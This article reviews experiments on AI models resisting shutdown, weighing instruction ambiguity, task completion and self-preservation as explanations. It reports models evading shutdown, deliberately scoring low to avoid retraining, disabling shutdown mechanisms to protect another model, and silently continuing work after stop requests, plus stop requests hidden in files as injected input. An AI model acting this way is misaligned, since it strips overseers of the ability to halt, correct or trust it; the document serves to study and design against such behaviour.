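In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a simpler explanation. The company's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was running the command that triggered the shutdown. Trying to submit its answers early or save its work counted as non-compliance, so the team's rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's.

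| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice only | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but no shutdown until the task is finished | 100% |

The team had adjusted the wording while observing Gemini's behavior, so they also tested it on two models they had not used in making those adjustments, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Both models also complied fully in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

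Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it resisted shutdown to finish the task. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning included the need to find a way to finish, or at least to keep its progress. The reasoning also often included doubt about whether the shutdown was real or the notice was part of the puzzle. This doubt appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs without the advance instruction and in 89% of those with it. The instruction cut the number of non-compliant runs with this doubt from about 310 to 140, and the number without the doubt from about 620 to fewer than 20.

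A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, reproduced both results in December 2025 using Palisade's code. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. With prompts modeled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of another 100 runs. The test shows a real drop but can't exclude a rate of 1 or 2%, because even a model with a true rate of 3% would produce no resistance in 100 runs about one time in twenty.

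Palisade had found that clearer instructions did not always prevent resistance. OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 47% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished. Wording explains part of the disagreement, because the DeepMind team tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own. The choice of models may explain more, because neither the DeepMind team nor the BlueDot participant tested Grok 4, the hardest of the three most capable models to stop. In February 2026, Palisade reported that explicit instructions also reduced, but did not eliminate, resistance in simulated trials of a robot controlled by a language model.

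Thorstad interprets the same figures differently, noting that they come from one study of one task with no serious harm at stake, and arguing that the results for most of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### What a clearer prompt changes

The DeepMind prompt removed an ambiguity, but it also added a strong command. Suppose an employee stays at her desk during a fire drill. She may not know that the drill applies to her, or she may know and prefer to finish her work. If her manager tells her that the drill comes before everything else, she will probably leave in either case, so her leaving doesn't reveal why she stayed. In the same way, resistance would disappear whether the models had only been unsure what the user wanted or had a tendency to avoid shutdown that a clear order overrides.

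As a third change, the new prompt told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes stopped without running anything, apparently as its way of accepting a shutdown. The strict score counted those runs as non-compliance, so some of the improvement came from fixing cases where Gemini had already been trying to comply.

Grok 4's results are hard to explain by ambiguity alone. Telling it to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished settled the conflict between the two instructions, but lowered resistance only from 72% to 67%. Resistance fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else. That version also used capital letters and the words "you must", so its forceful wording may have mattered more than its clarity. Alternatively, Grok 4 may have interpreted the milder versions as part of a puzzle, as Gemini often did.

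Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, turn the DeepMind approach into a general test. If clarifying a task's priorities eliminates a behavior, unclear intent probably caused it. Two of the DeepMind researchers advised their project. They applied the test to a scenario in which models read that they would be retrained instead of deployed if they scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in about 60% of runs and o3 in 32%. After edits meant to clarify what the user wanted, the rates fell to as low as 4% for R1 and 0% for o3.

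These edits avoided the main objection to the DeepMind prompt because they did not order the models to do well. But one version marked the passage about retraining as something models should ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file. Both may have made the threat less noticeable or less believable, as well as clarifying the user's intent. *Why Did My Model Do That?* acknowledges this weakness of prompt edits.

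### The dispute in the comments

A critic made a similar objection in the comments under the Google DeepMind post. It was based on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. The critic argued that a model could work out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and still obey an explicit order, because it currently gives orders more weight. Developers could fix each case with another instruction, but the same reasoning would still operate in cases nobody had foreseen. The critic expected this reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

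One of the DeepMind authors replied by separating a narrow form of this reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general form, training has made the model preserve itself whatever it is doing. The author thought the narrow form and ordinary instruction following were enough to explain the results. If so, the experiment provides no evidence for the general form, although it doesn't rule it out.

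The critic answered that the narrow form had always been the worry. A model can resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive if it works out in each new conversation that staying on would help with its current goal. For the DeepMind author, the main question was whether a model obeys a user who states which constraints come first, because the author thinks the worst outcomes are much easier to avoid if it does.

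Another commenter doubted that a general instruction to follow the user's intent would stop the resistance unless it mentioned shutdown. The author agreed, because the user's intent is unclear to the model in this strange situation. This matters in practice because a developer can't list every conflict in advance.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Shutdown resistance has at least three possible explanations: an unclear instruction, a strong push to finish tasks, and a drive to survive. To separate them, an experimenter has to make the user's wishes clear without giving an order, and test models that have no task left to finish. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

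| Prompt | Unclear instruction | Push to finish | Drive to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, shutdown notice | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| The same, but the user doesn't mind an unfinished task | Complies | May still resist | Resists |
| The same notice, with an order to put shutdown first | Complies | Complies if the order is strong enough | Complies if the order is strong enough |
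| Task finished, shutdown notice | Complies | Complies | Resists |
| Task finished, notice of permanent deletion | Complies | Complies | Resists, perhaps more |

The DeepMind team's main result belongs in the third row, where all three explanations can predict compliance. Their test with a finished task is close to the fourth row and is better evidence against a drive to survive. But that test replaced the notice with a direct instruction to shut down, which might have overridden a weak drive. Testing the last row would be the most informative, but neither team reports doing so.

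The team did threaten to wipe and replace Gemini, but only in a prompt that already gave shutdown top priority. If that instruction had reduced resistance to one run in 5,000 and the threat had then doubled it, a test of 1,000 runs would still most likely have found none. Palisade paired a weaker instruction with a warning that the model would never run again, and resistance rose. Both results could be right if a threat has a visible effect only when the instruction is weak. Experimenters should therefore include instructions of medium strength, which keep resistance rates away from 0% and 100%.

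A full factorial design could combine three instructions (none, a statement that an unfinished task is fine, and an order), two stages of the task, and three notices (ordinary shutdown, deletion of the model, and deletion of an unrelated file). With five wordings for each of the 18 combinations and 100 runs per wording, it would need 9,000 runs per model, far fewer than Palisade's 100,000 trials.

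### Related experiments that vary the motives

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran an experiment of this general kind at the UK AI Security Institute. They independently varied 12 features of the situation across 11 scenarios and 23 models. In one scenario, an AI assistant could hide a message that recommended discontinuing it. Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning they changed what the model could gain by misbehaving. The other six, such as the date or irrelevant filler text, were not.

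The two groups of features predicted misbehavior about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting its goals in conflict with people's, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it how independently to act. Threats to the model were not among the largest effects. These results count against a strong general drive to survive, but not against a weak one.

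They also warn that if a scenario with a threat is adjusted until a model misbehaves, the result may be partly due to luck, as when a prompt wins a search. Removing the threat may then lower the rate of misbehavior even if the model doesn't respond to threats. To reduce this problem, they adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. With clear rules and a working procedure, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, and blocking the official procedure raised it by 15.7. Stressing that success was critical made no difference, and adding what the researchers call existential framing changed the rate by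 half a percentage point. The models seem to have responded mainly to whether the shortcut was allowed and whether they needed it to finish. But they took so few shortcuts to begin with that the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the framing.

### Prompts that stress the goal

Google DeepMind published further research in March 2026 on how prompts affect such behavior. According to the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), earlier findings of blackmail and other covert resistance to shutdown stemmed largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk dropped to almost nothing. The researchers also noted that businesses almost never include such language in their prompts.

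Kahn doesn't name the paper, but the description fits *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, that study placed agents in realistic scenarios where they could preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Misbehavior was rare but highly sensitive to short prompt passages that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative.

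In Apollo Research's example of language that stresses a goal, a plain prompt states that the model's goal is to advance renewable energy. The stronger version tells the model to make sure it achieves the goal in the long term and adds, "Nothing else matters." A model could reasonably read this as permission to ignore other instructions, including one to shut down.

Removing language that stresses the goal is a different test from adding an order to shut down, because it weakens the push toward the goal without introducing a competing command. If resistance then disappears, it is less likely that the model has a drive to survive that operates regardless of the prompt. But the result doesn't show whether the resistance came from an unclear instruction or a push to finish the task, since the stronger wording makes the goal seem more important and also makes it less clear what else the user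 cares about.

Kahn reports that researchers at two University of California campuses found resistance without such language. They gave a model a job that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven models they tested sometimes protected the other model. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs on average when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it didn't. An emphasis on the goal can't explain that difference. But introducing a second model also adds a relationship and a story, and the researchers list role-playing as a possible cause.

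### Why resistance caused by ambiguity can still be dangerous

An agent that misreads an instruction can do as much damage as one that wants to survive. The Google DeepMind team call this accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intends. They consider it a legitimate concern because developers can't be sure their instructions cover every situation an agent will meet. Someone who sees an agent deleting the wrong files may have time to type "stop", but not to explain that stopping takes priority over the original task.

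In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested requests like this on recent models. They inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of agents at work and recorded what the model did next. The request came either with a way for the agent to check whether it was from its trusted operator, or as plain text with no way to check. They also hid stop requests in files and other data that the agent read during its task, where an attacker might put them and an agent should ignore them. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of computer tasks.

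| Model | Didn't stop, could check | Didn't stop, couldn't check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

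A model that ignores an unverified request may be acting sensibly, since it can't tell whether the request came from an operator or an attacker. Fable 5 ignored almost every hidden request but also 23% of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error. Giving models the option to verify requests reduced non-compliance for six of the seven. That option came with a list of permitted responses and a reminder about checking, which may account for some of the improvement.

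When the agents had no option to check, they kept working without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of the non-compliant responses across this test and a second set of coding tasks. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the non-compliance.

Confirming who sent the request did not always help either. In sessions recorded from real software developers, only 1.4% of responses were non-compliant, but 61% of those came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents tried to finish or submit their work before stopping. Kimi K3 treated a stop request about its token budget as a deadline and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Telling agents that the task had been canceled produced the least non-compliance in all three sets of sessions, as one would expect if they had kept working to finish the task.

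Developers can reduce these failures by stating in advance that a stop request outranks the task and by giving the agent a way to verify such requests. They also need a way to cut off the agent's access from outside, because a shutdown that depends on the model's cooperation can fail if the model misunderstands the request.
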